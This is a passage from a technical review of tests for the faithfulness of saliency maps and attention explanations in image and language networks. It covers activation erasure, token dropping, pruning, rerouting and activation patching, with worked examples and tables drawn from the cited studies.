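Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD by searching for minimal sufficient pixel sets, which are sets that are enough for the network to keep its label and have no smaller subset that is also enough. A photograph can have several such sets. The search has to replace all the other pixels, so its results depend on what the network receives in their place.

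Their main search tool, ReX, ranks pixels by their estimated responsibility for the label and extracts a set of pixels from that ranking. They also ran its extraction step on rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2) and 150 random photographs from each of three datasets (ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-v2 and PASCAL-VOC). Each set had to preserve the label with at least a given fraction of the original confidence, from 0 to 90%. For comparison, they hid the remaining pixels with four fixed fills (minimum, maximum, average and zero) and with two versions of layer masking.

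In one photograph of an ibex, EfficientNet-V2 kept the label "ibex" with each of the four fills, although none of the pixels left visible showed the animal. The set found with ConvAD overlapped part of the ibex. The result was the same for a photograph of a platypus.

Chanchal and colleagues attribute such cases to the fill, which may itself carry meaning for the network. That is plausible, but the network may also have recognized the ibex by its surroundings, in which case a set without the ibex would be faithful. We can't tell which explanation is right from the pictures alone. Changing the fill while keeping the visible pixels would help, because pixels that are sufficient by themselves should preserve the label with other fills too.

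In the robustness test, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each pixel set onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the network still gave the original label. They report that ConvAD's sets were 30–40% more robust on average than those of the other methods. No single fill was consistently second best. All methods did worse on the photographs, where the network gave the original label for ConvAD's sets only about 20% of the time, even at the 90% confidence level.

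They also checked whether the sets found for one network worked for a second. ConvAD's transfer rate was up to 22% better. They take transfer as a sign that a set contains truly discriminative features rather than a shortcut. But two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut, and a set can be faithful to one network without working for another.

A bigger problem is that ConvAD's sets are often larger. The table gives the average set size as a percentage of the image, for ReX on ImageNet-1k at the 90% confidence level.

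| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY-12GF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20.3 | 18.3 | 10.2 |
| Maximum | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Zero | 11.0 | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| Average | 13.0 | 17.4 | 6.7 |
| Layer masking | 7.7 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| ConvAD | 23.8 | 26.7 | 15.9 |

A larger piece of the photograph should be easier to recognize against a new background, and more networks should recognize it. Chanchal and colleagues discount the high transfer of an ablated version of layer masking because its sets were so large. The same objection applies to ConvAD. Its advantage in robustness over the fixed fills was most prominent for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, where its sets were at least 40% larger than those from any fixed fill. For ResNet-50, the sets found with the minimum and maximum fills were nearly as large as ConvAD's.

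Set size doesn't fully explain ConvAD's advantage in robustness. On RegNetY, layer masking found sets almost as large as ConvAD's, yet Chanchal and colleagues report that ConvAD was much more robust. They also removed pixels from each set at random, favouring those with low scores, until the network changed its label or fell below the required confidence. ConvAD's sets contained relatively few unnecessary pixels. Measuring how much of the advantage comes from the erasure would still require comparing sets of equal size.

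### Dropping image tokens in a transformer

Vision transformers allow a simpler form of erasure. A typical one cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers exchange information between tokens and can process any number of them, so Jain and colleagues delete the unwanted region's tokens before the first attention layer. The other tokens keep their positions, and no layer computes activations for the deleted region, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement value.

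After dropping the erased region's tokens, ViT-S, a small transformer, kept its original prediction far more often than ResNet-50 did with black patches. When its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received black patches, so dropping tokens explains only part of the difference.

Their comparison of LIME maps bears on whether a map depends on the model. They removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed at about the same rate with all four maps, so the test could not distinguish a map of that network from noise. On ViT-S, the predictions changed fastest with the network's own map, followed by the map from the other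 ViT-S. Removing patches by the ResNet-50 map or the random one had little effect.

The same maps became distinguishable on a ResNet-50 trained with half the patches missing. The failure on the ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore due at least as much to how the patches were removed as to the quality of the maps. This is a strong reason to be cautious about deletion tests on convolutional networks. Picard and colleagues had also found that these tests are sensitive to the replacement value.

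In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) dropped one token at a time and scored each token by the resulting loss of confidence. They compared three transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabelled images. For each of 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, they divided the highest score outside the box drawn around the object by the highest score inside it. The average ratio was 0.64 for the label-trained network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE.

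The photographs and the architecture were the same, so the differences must come from what the networks had learned. In some photographs, the most influential token covered a watermark. But a high ratio doesn't always mean that the network used bad evidence, since Kang and colleagues found that some boxes missed part of the object. Dropping single tokens also doesn't reveal redundant evidence.

Some newer models limit how finely an experimenter can erase. *SpurLens* (2025) applies token dropping to models that process both images and text. One of them, Qwen2-VL, later merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens, so the smallest area that can be removed is 28 × 28 pixels.

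A more serious problem is that the success of token dropping on ImageNet may not carry over to networks fine-tuned on narrower datasets, such as medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer labels "healthy" after irrelevant patches are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. The paper measures missingness bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when patches go missing, with 0 meaning no shift. On one medical image dataset, black patches gave a bias of 0.170. Making the transformer's attention layers ignore the masked patches, in the style of Jain and colleagues, lowered it only to 0.150.

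Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores with a fitted linear formula. It reduced the bias to 0.009 on the same dataset. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial effect in the output. But the measure depends only on how often each class occurs, so a network could score zero while misclassifying individual scans. MCal is also fitted to reproduce the complete image's prediction from the masked image, so it may hide some of the real loss of evidence that a saliency test should detect.

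### Leakage and unnatural activations

A filter window that straddles the border of a mask combines erased and visible inputs in one number, and no later step can separate them. Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, which is worst for scattered masks because most windows then straddle a border. They set τ to 0 in all their experiments and call this the strictest setting, although by their own definition it erases the fewest activations and allows the most leakage.

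As written, the algorithm runs the first convolution on the unaltered photograph. At τ = 0, activations that straddle the region's border survive and carry some of the erased pixels' content into the rest of the network. The first filter in ResNet-50 is 7 pixels wide, so these activations can include pixels up to six deep in the masked region. Layer masking avoids this by setting the masked pixels to zero before the first filter. A higher τ would reduce the leakage but also erase visible evidence along the border. Dropping tokens avoids both problems when the region follows the patch boundaries. When it doesn't, Jain and colleagues drop every token the region touches, which also removes a little of the visible image.

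ConvAD still gives later layers blocks of zeros next to ordinary activations, although Chanchal and colleagues present it as a way to avoid off-distribution inputs. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the border between zeros and ordinary activations produces unusually strong activations. In their experiment, setting the region to zero in every layer worked barely better than painting it grey. Zeros also lower any average over positions, and ConvAD, unlike layer masking, does not rescale the average to compensate. This could reduce the network's confidence, which may be one reason ConvAD needs more pixels to reach a given confidence level.

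Dropping tokens can be off-distribution too, because the network normally receives all 196 tokens in training. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second ViT-S with half the tokens missing. This second model responded to missing tokens much as the original did, which suggests the original handled them well. Anyone using the method on another network would need to repeat the check, given the results on medical images.

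### Using region erasure to check a saliency map

Suppose a map highlights a heron's beak. An experimenter can erase the beak region's activations in every layer and compare the drop in the class score with the drops from erasing similar regions elsewhere. An unusually large drop means that the score depended on something in that region. As with any necessity test, a small drop may only mean that the evidence was redundant.

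This kind of test is still more like covering the beak than erasing activations in one layer. Because the region is missing from the start, the drop can include the effect of units that were inactive on the original photograph, like h₃ in the worked example. In the later layers of a convolutional network, erasing the positions over the beak also removes some information about the surrounding reeds.

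None of these experiments recomputed an existing gradient map during the altered run. A plain gradient map would automatically go blank in the interior of the erased region. Grad-CAM may instead highlight the region at τ = 0. If the mask has shrunk to nothing before the last convolutional layer, the positions over the beak contain information from their surroundings, and the map can legitimately highlight them. It would therefore be more useful to compare how the map changes outside the region.

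Region erasure also removes every channel in the region, so it can test whether the network needed the activations at the beak's location, but not whether it responded to the beak's shape, its colour or the texture of the feathers beside it. Distinguishing these requires erasing individual channels and leaving the region's other channels active.

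## Erasing the internal units that an explanation ranks highest

Some explanations score a network's internal units instead of the input's pixels or words. An experimenter can then use these scores to choose which units to erase. If the scores are faithful, erasing the highest-ranked units should change the output more than erasing the same number of other units, and keeping only the highest-ranked units should leave the output roughly unchanged. Researchers have mostly run the first test on language and the second on images.

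### Erasing parts of a word's representation

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single dimensions of a word vector (the list of numbers that represents a word), hidden units, and whole words. Only erasing hidden units is activation erasure in the strict sense, because erasing the other two alters the input.

Their measure starts from S = −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. S is zero when the network is certain and right, and it grows as P falls. The importance of a dimension d is the average relative rise in S after setting d to zero:

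I(d) = (1/|E|) Σₑ [S(e, ¬d) − S(e)] / S(e)

Here E is the set of examples and ¬d means "with d erased". (The paper prints the numerator in the opposite order, but its scores are positive for harmful erasures, which fits the order given here.)

If an erasure lowers P from 0.8 to 0.4, S rises from 0.22 to 0.92 and the score is 3.1. If it lowers P from 0.99 to 0.5, the score is 68. Examples on which the network was very confident therefore dominate the average. This affects comparisons between networks. Erasing the word "wonderful" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sentence in both directions, and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is better at focusing on words that indicate sentiment, but it may also have scored higher because it was more confident before the erasure.

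They trained small networks to label words by part of speech and similar properties, using 50-dimensional GloVe word vectors. Dimension 31 was by far the most important in almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 took its place. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over most of the other dimensions, and accuracy did not fall. Both dimensions were correlated with how common a word is, and the networks could evidently use information from other dimensions instead. Dimension 31's high score correctly reflected its importance to the first network, but it did not mean that the task required that dimension.

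Li and colleagues also found that importance was spread more evenly among hidden units in the higher layers, so erasing any one of them did less damage. Erasing a single unit is therefore a less informative test in those layers, even if the explanation is correct.

### Erasing attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which give each word or sentence i a weight αᵢ and output the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the representation of i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They look like a ready-made saliency map, and people often display them as a heatmap over the text.

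Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights are faithful at least to the part of the network that comes after them:

1. Run the network on a text and record its output probabilities, p.
2. Set the chosen attention weights to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Run the classification layer a second time to get new probabilities, q.

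If the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), erasing the first and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the classification layer a kind of input it was not trained on.

Because the remaining weights are rescaled, erasing weight i has the same effect as keeping all the weights and replacing hᵢ with m, the weighted average of the other representations. The sum changes by αᵢ(hᵢ − m). Erasing an item with a large weight therefore has little effect if its representation resembles the average of the rest, as it might in a review that makes the same complaint in every sentence.

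Serrano and Smith used networks that sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Their main network applies attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They erased weights only in the last attention layer, which usually covered ten or fewer sentences.

The first experiment compared the effects of erasing the item with the highest weight and erasing a random item. One measure of effect was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs before and after erasure, which is 0 for identical outputs and at most about 0.69. Erasing the top item nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions were near-ties. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's.

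The other measure was whether the predicted class changed. Depending on the dataset, erasing the top item changed the class while erasing a random item did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts. Neither erasure changed it in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says that removing low-attention words sometimes caused "catastrophic failures" in this study. That overstates the result, because erasing a random item rarely had a much larger effect than erasing the top one.

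Erasing one item at a time misses evidence that several sentences share, so Serrano and Smith also erased items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight.

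Ranking by attention often did better than random order but clearly worse than ranking by the gradient. Of the 16 networks whose encoder first mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences, ten needed fewer erasures with the gradient than with attention on over half of their test texts. In all 16, the texts that needed fewer erasures with the gradient outnumbered those that needed fewer with attention by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of the attention weight and the gradient often did slightly better still. This makes sense because the product combines how much of an item reaches the classifier with how it affects the output.

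None of the rankings was optimal, and some networks' decisions did not change until almost every item had been removed. These figures also exclude texts whose predicted class never changed. An explanation that needs hundreds of words to account for a decision is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

Much of the problem came from the encoder. A recurrent encoder can spread the evidence in one word over the whole text, and with such encoders the predicted class changed only after many items were erased. It changed after fewer erasures with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. A heatmap of attention weights over words can therefore mislead in two ways. The weight may not match the item's effect on the output, and the item may contain evidence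 from elsewhere in the text.

### The debate about attention as explanation

In the same year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace criticized attention more broadly in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effects of leaving out words. When they searched for very different attention weights that gave almost the same output, they usually found them. They argued that if two incompatible heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be the faithful one.

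Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but dispute the second. Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes attention. The average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single score. Its success is not surprising and doesn't show that any network would compute such weights by itself.

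Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to imitate the outputs of the first while attending to different words. For each text, training minimized

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the distance between the two networks' predictions, the second measures how far their attention weights diverge, and λ sets the balance between them. On IMDB, one such network's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014, while its attention weights diverged by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. Alternative weights therefore exist even under this stricter condition, although they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

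As a further check, they imposed different sets of attention weights on a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In the first two tasks, the network uses hospital notes to detect diabetes and to distinguish two kinds of anaemia. In the other two, SST and IMDB, it judges the sentiment of sentences and film reviews.

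| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than the alternative weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that attention captures a kind of word importance that is "not model-dependent". This result supports attention as a guide to the task, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness because the score, as in ROAR, is measured on a different network.

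The imitating network doesn't show whether the original's attention map is faithful. It has different weights from the original, so it may rely on different words, and then both attention maps could be faithful. Serrano and Smith's erasure test avoids this problem by using only one network. The test overrides the part that computes attention, but it measures only how the later layers use the attention weights they receive.

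Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets, these scored almost as well as networks with ordinary attention (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). They conclude that such tasks are useless for testing attention because the network hardly needs it.

### Attention tests on newer networks

Most of this debate concerned classifiers with one or two attention layers on top of an encoder. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the results may not apply to language models that generate text one word at a time. These are transformers, which use attention in every layer, so a word's influence can take many routes.

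In a transformer, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values carry the content that the weights mix together. A technique called Value Zeroing, as *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) defines it, sets the value of token j to zero and leaves all queries and keys as they were. It then scores the effect on the representation of token i:

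Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ with j erased, xᵢ)

If the representation changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the score is 0.4. If it shrinks from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), the score is zero. Unlike Serrano and Smith's test, this one erases a token's content without redistributing its attention weight. But the score measures how much token j contributed to another token's representation, and the output may not depend on that representation.

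Recent tests of attention have given mixed results. *CVTA* (2026) repeats the zero-and-rescale procedure on a network that forecasts several related quantities over time. It compares the three highest-weighted variables with the three lowest-weighted and concludes that the weights are faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tests a network that distinguishes real speech from fakes. For replayed recordings, attention correlated fairly well with the measured effect of interventions (0.62). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. The attention map was stable in both settings, so stability did not indicate faithfulness. For synthetic speech, the network consistently attended to a branch whose removal lowered its error rate.

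*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a much larger effect from covering image regions instead of erasing activations. A vision-language model's accuracy on questions about visual details fell by 47.3 percentage points when the regions it attended to most were covered, compared with 6.1 points for random regions. The effect is clearly real, but random regions are a weak control because the answer usually depends on one small object, and any map that marked that object would do well on this test.

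More recent work also supports combining attention with gradients. *Reading Why* (2026) tests word rankings by deleting words. For a standard transformer, the product of attention and gradient gave the best ranking, except for the one found by trying every deletion.

A gate that erases tokens exactly isn't necessarily a good guide to how much each token matters. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) tested this in state space models, another type of image network, with such a gate built in. When the researchers deleted tokens, gradient times input ranked the evidence better than the gate's values used as a saliency map, although they note that their measure may favour gradients. The gate beat a simple rule based on position only when the researchers shifted the scans so that the nodule no longer lay where the rule predicted.

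### Pruning a network for a single photograph

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, used a sufficiency test to make saliency maps. For one photograph x, they looked for a mask M that keeps a limited number of units and changes the output as little as possible:

minimize |f(x, M) − f(x)|

Trying every mask is impossible, so they estimated each unit's contribution as the absolute value of its activation times its derivative. They erased the units with the lowest estimates and used the gradient of the remaining network as the saliency map. The procedure takes two backward passes.

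Erasing about 70% of the units in ResNet-50 changed the output by 15% on average. Roughly half of the units could be erased without changing the output at all. Many of those were probably silent (their activation was already zero), and erasing a silent unit doesn't change the gradient map either. Any change in the map must therefore come from erasing units that were active but contributed little.

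The ordinary gradient map marked much of the background, but as the pruning proceeded, the map concentrated on the object. Nobody seems to have run this as a test of the original map, but Khakzar and colleagues came close when they erased activations and recomputed a gradient map for the same photograph to get a better map. Their result shows that the ordinary map depended on the model, but largely on units that did little for this prediction. This isn't an error in the gradient, because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

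The new maps were about as sensitive to randomized weights as plain gradient maps were. They also did well when Khakzar and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained, but the results got worse again with pruning as heavy as 95%.

### Units that preserve the output without having carried the evidence

Two years later, much of the same team found a flaw in the pruning objective. A small network illustrates it:

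h = ReLU(x)

a = ReLU(h)

b = ReLU(1 − h)

y = a + b

At x = 1, h and a are 1, b is 0 and y is 1. The whole output comes through h and a. If we erase both and keep only b, b rises to 1 because h is gone, so y is still 1. The mask that keeps only b therefore satisfies the pruning objective perfectly, although b was 0 in the original run. With this mask, the output is 1 for every x, so it doesn't depend on the input.

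Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, built a pruning algorithm and ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The algorithm repeatedly erases the active unit with the smallest estimated contribution, never an inactive one, until 10% of the units remain. About 69% of the units it kept had been inactive on the original photograph.

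That algorithm was designed to fail, so it shows only that bad solutions exist. Distillation guided routing, an existing method that learns an adjustable gate for each unit, gives better evidence. When the gates started fully open, about 8% of the units it kept had originally been inactive. The share was higher when the gates started at random values, so the result depends on a setting that the method's inventors had not discussed.

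The researchers also generated images that maximized the output of each pruned network. For a photograph of figs, the units with the largest estimated contributions produced an image of figs, while most of the sets found by pruning produced something like noise. These comparisons are by eye, but they are consistent with the count of silent units.

Their remedy is to select units by contribution. With zero as the reference value, an inactive unit always has a contribution of zero, so this rule never selects one. They then freeze all the other units at their original values instead of setting them to zero, and compute the gradient through the selected units alone. This leaves the network's state unchanged, so no inactive unit can become active. However, this is no longer a sufficiency test, because the frozen units still contribute to the output.

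Applying integrated gradients to units in this way worked better than applying it to pixels. In the remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object), the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.574 for units and 0.741 for pixels, compared with 0.584 for Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that a unit stands for a group of related pixels, so its score accounts for their correlation. They also argue that zero is a more natural reference value for a unit than for a pixel, because an inactive unit indicates that its pattern is absent, while a black pixel may be part of the picture.

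A unit's silence can itself be evidence, so this argument does not always hold. In the worked example with h₃, the second input mattered partly because it kept a unit with a negative effect silent. A rule that gives every silent unit zero importance leaves out this effect. It can show which active units contributed to the output, but not everything the output depended on.

### Keeping a few channels

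In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) searched for the smallest set of channels that is enough to maintain a class score. They used a late layer of the convolutional network GoogLeNet, with 528 channels of 14 × 14 positions each. Their mask multiplies all positions in a channel by the same value, between 0 and 1. For each of 21 set sizes, they looked for the mask that gave the highest class score, then took the smallest set that scored at least as high as the original.

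In the main example, 25 of the 528 channels were enough to reach the original class score. However, the search maximizes the class score instead of reproducing the original computation. Some channels count against the class, and dropping them can raise the score. A small set may therefore reach the original score partly because those channels are gone.

Fong and colleagues turn the mask into a heatmap by adding up the activations of the selected channels at each position. This heatmap has the same weakness as Ablation-CAM, because the mask acts on all positions at once and so doesn't show which ones mattered. They also average the masks over all images of a class to find channels specific to that class, which avoids the problem because the average isn't used to identify positions.

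The results of such tests also depend on what replaces the erased units, probably even more than in a necessity test, because these tests replace nearly all the units. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) keeps the top-ranked components of a language model and either sets the others to zero or replaces them with activations from another input. Gradient-based methods that did very well with activations from another input did not do nearly as well with zeros.

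### Rerouting

Masking the input can also activate units that were inactive. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) argue in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that a saliency map can get an excellent insertion score by making different units produce the same answer. To demonstrate this, they searched directly for masks that maximize the class probability with five different amounts of the input covered, and averaged these masks into a saliency map.

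They measured rerouting by comparing the last convolutional layer's activations for the original and masked images. The mean squared difference is 0 if nothing changed, and the cosine similarity is 1 if the pattern stayed the same. They also ran versions of the search that block certain updates to the mask. One blocks updates that would activate a unit that was inactive on the original image. A stricter one blocks any update that would move a unit further from its original activation. The table gives the results for VGG16 on ImageNet.

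| Method | Insertion score | Squared difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search | 0.729 | 3.619 | 0.344 |
| Silent units stay silent | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| All units stay near original values | 0.512 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | 0.573 | 0.640 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.755 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 1.173 | 0.260 |

The unrestricted search produced maps that looked like noise, but it had by far the best insertion score and by far the largest squared difference. Its deletion score was 0.185, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.102.

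Zhang and Mcmillan then applied the search to completely black images, which contain nothing to explain. The unrestricted version produced an explanation for 93% to 98% of them, depending on the network. Keeping silent units silent reduced this to at most 0.4%. The unrestricted search probably succeeds because it fills the covered area with a single colour, so the shape of the mask alone can create a pattern in black and that colour that the network recognises as the class.

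Activating units that were originally inactive seems to be the main cause. A version of the search that only stopped active units from weakening still produced explanations for about 95% of black images on VGG16, though hardly any on ResNet-50. This fits Khakzar and colleagues' finding that output-preserving sets can consist largely of originally inactive units.

However, the deviation of activations is quite a rough measure of rerouting. Suppose a network recognizes a heron by its beak, and a faithful map masks everything else. The units that respond to the reeds become inactive, which raises the squared difference even though the computation from the beak to "heron" is unchanged. Scattered masks also disturb activations because they are off-distribution, which may explain why integrated gradients had an even lower cosine similarity than the unrestricted search. The restricted searches limit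 the deviation by design, so their good results on this measure are expected. Zhang and Mcmillan describe the measure as a proxy and suggest looking for better ones. Counting how much of the masked output comes from units that were inactive before masking would measure rerouting more directly.

### What necessity and sufficiency tests establish

If erasing the top-ranked units lowers the output far more than comparable random erasures do, the network needed something in those units, given that the rest of the network was in place. If keeping only the top-ranked units preserves the output, those units can produce it, but that doesn't mean they did, as unit b showed.

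Redundancy affects both tests. In the table, unit a is 1 in the original run and the output is 1 in every row.

| How the output uses a and b | b in the original run | Output with a erased | Output with only a kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both needed: min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough: max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b wakes up only if a is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

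In the third row, neither unit seems to matter under the necessity test. An explanation that includes only a passes the sufficiency test, and so would one that includes only b, although a faithful explanation would include both. In the fourth row, only a carried the evidence, but the results of both tests are the same as in the third. Erasing a and b together doesn't distinguish the rows either, since the output falls to 0 in both.

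Freezing b at its original value while erasing a does separate them. The output stays at 1 in the third row and drops to 0 in the fourth. Freezing thus blocks backups that become active during the altered run, such as the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* found in language models. It doesn't help with evidence that was already duplicated in the original run, so the experimenter then has to erase groups of units together. A sufficiency test is likewise more convincing if the units it keeps have the same activations as in the original run, because then they are at least not doing something new.

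Training the network to handle erasures would make the altered states less artificial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as requiring both that the scores predict the effects of a given family of interventions and that the network was trained with such interventions. By this definition, a map can be faithful for one kind of erasure and not for another. Training with erasures may make the test less informative, however. When Li and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which erases random units during training, importance spread more evenly over the dimensions. A network trained to work without any given unit is easier to test fairly, but erasing a single unit will reveal less about what the network normally uses.

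## Replacing activations with those from a second image

Activation patching works like activation erasure, except that the replacement values come from running the network on a second image. Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a network the water behind a heron in a photograph affects the prediction. She runs the network on the photograph and on a version with a dry field instead of the water, and stores the activations from both runs. She then runs the original photograph again, overwrites some activations in one layer with those from the dry-field run, and computes the remaining layers.

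If the score for "heron" drops as far as it does when the field replaces the water, the overwritten activations carried the water's whole effect. Copying activations the other way, from the original run into the second one, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original score.

The small network from the worked example shows what we gain by replacing activations with those from a second image instead of with zeros. Its output is y = 2h₁ + h₂ − 4h₃. The original input (1, 1) gives the hidden units (1, 1, 0), and a second input (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0.5).

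| Copied from the second run | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| h₃ | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1 |
| h₂ and h₃ | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0 |

Setting h₃ to zero did not change the output, because h₃ was already zero. Replacing it with its value from the second run lowers the output by 2. Patching can therefore detect that a unit being zero affected the output, but only relative to the chosen second input.

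### Why the two images have to match

Replacing activations with those from a second image disrupts the network less than setting them to zero, because the network does produce the replacement values on a real image. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives this reason for replacing one attention head's output for a galaxy with its output for another galaxy. The paired galaxies differ by less than 0.001 on average in redshift, a measure of how far the expansion of the universe has stretched their light, so a difference in redshift can hardly explain the effect of the swap.

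The copied activations may form an unrealistic combination even though each value is realistic. Copying only h₂ in the example produces (1, 0, 0), the same impossible state as erasing it. A close match between the two images reduces this problem, because most activations are similar in both runs. It also affects what the result means, because if the version with the field also has a brighter sky, the copied activations may include the effect of the sky.

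*V-SEAM* (2025) produces the second image by editing a single attribute, object or relation in the picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Noise is easier to apply, but it destroys all the visual evidence at once, so the test cannot isolate a cue such as the water. Noise also brings back the off-distribution problem that a matched image is meant to reduce.

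The effect also depends on how many positions are copied. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies how models answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models expect. Replacing only the last token's activations, as researchers often do when patching language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged in nine vision-language models, because visual information is spread over many tokens. Replacing the activations of the whole sequence had a much larger effect, while replacing only those of the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers.

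### How long a cue stays where it entered

In *Inference Dynamics*, Ruiqi Wang and Mingming Lu measured how deep into a network one can still remove a visual cue's influence by replacing the activations at the cue's location. Their main datasets contain deliberate shortcuts. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object, each of which matches the car type 95% of the time.

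Because these images are composites, Wang and Lu could swap the background or remove the second object without altering the bird or the car. They kept a pair of images only if the change lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

They tested ResNet-50 at 17 depths and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks of layers, at 13. At each depth, they replaced activations only in that layer, at the cue's location, whereas region erasure masks every layer at once. Each replacement started from the two intact runs.

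Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement at layer l removes:

Wₗ = (z(x) − zₗ) / (z(x) − z(x′))

Here z(x) is the class score for the original image, z(x′) is the score for the image without the cue, and zₗ is the score after the replacement. If removing the cue lowers the score from 10 to 6, and the replacement lowers it from 10 to 6.4, withdrawability is (10 − 6.4)/(10 − 6) = 0.9. If the replacement lowers the score only to 9.6, withdrawability is 0.1.

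Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's location:

Lₗ = Σ(u in cue) ‖hₗ(u) − h′ₗ(u)‖ / Σ(all u) ‖hₗ(u) − h′ₗ(u)‖

The sums run over positions u. The activations in the two runs are h and h′, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the channels.

A network with two positions shows how the two measures can differ. In the first layer, the left position contains the cue, with value 4, and the right position contains 1. In the next layer, the left position keeps its value and the right position adds the left value to its own, giving (4, 5). The output is the right value, 5. Without the cue, both layers contain (0, 1) and the output is 1.

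Replacing the left activation before the addition lowers the output from 5 to 1, so withdrawability is 1. Replacing it after the addition leaves the output at 5, so withdrawability is 0. At that point the two runs still differ by 4 on both the left and the right, so locality is 0.5. The cue is still detectable at its original location, although replacing the activation there no longer changes the output.

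### Lock-in

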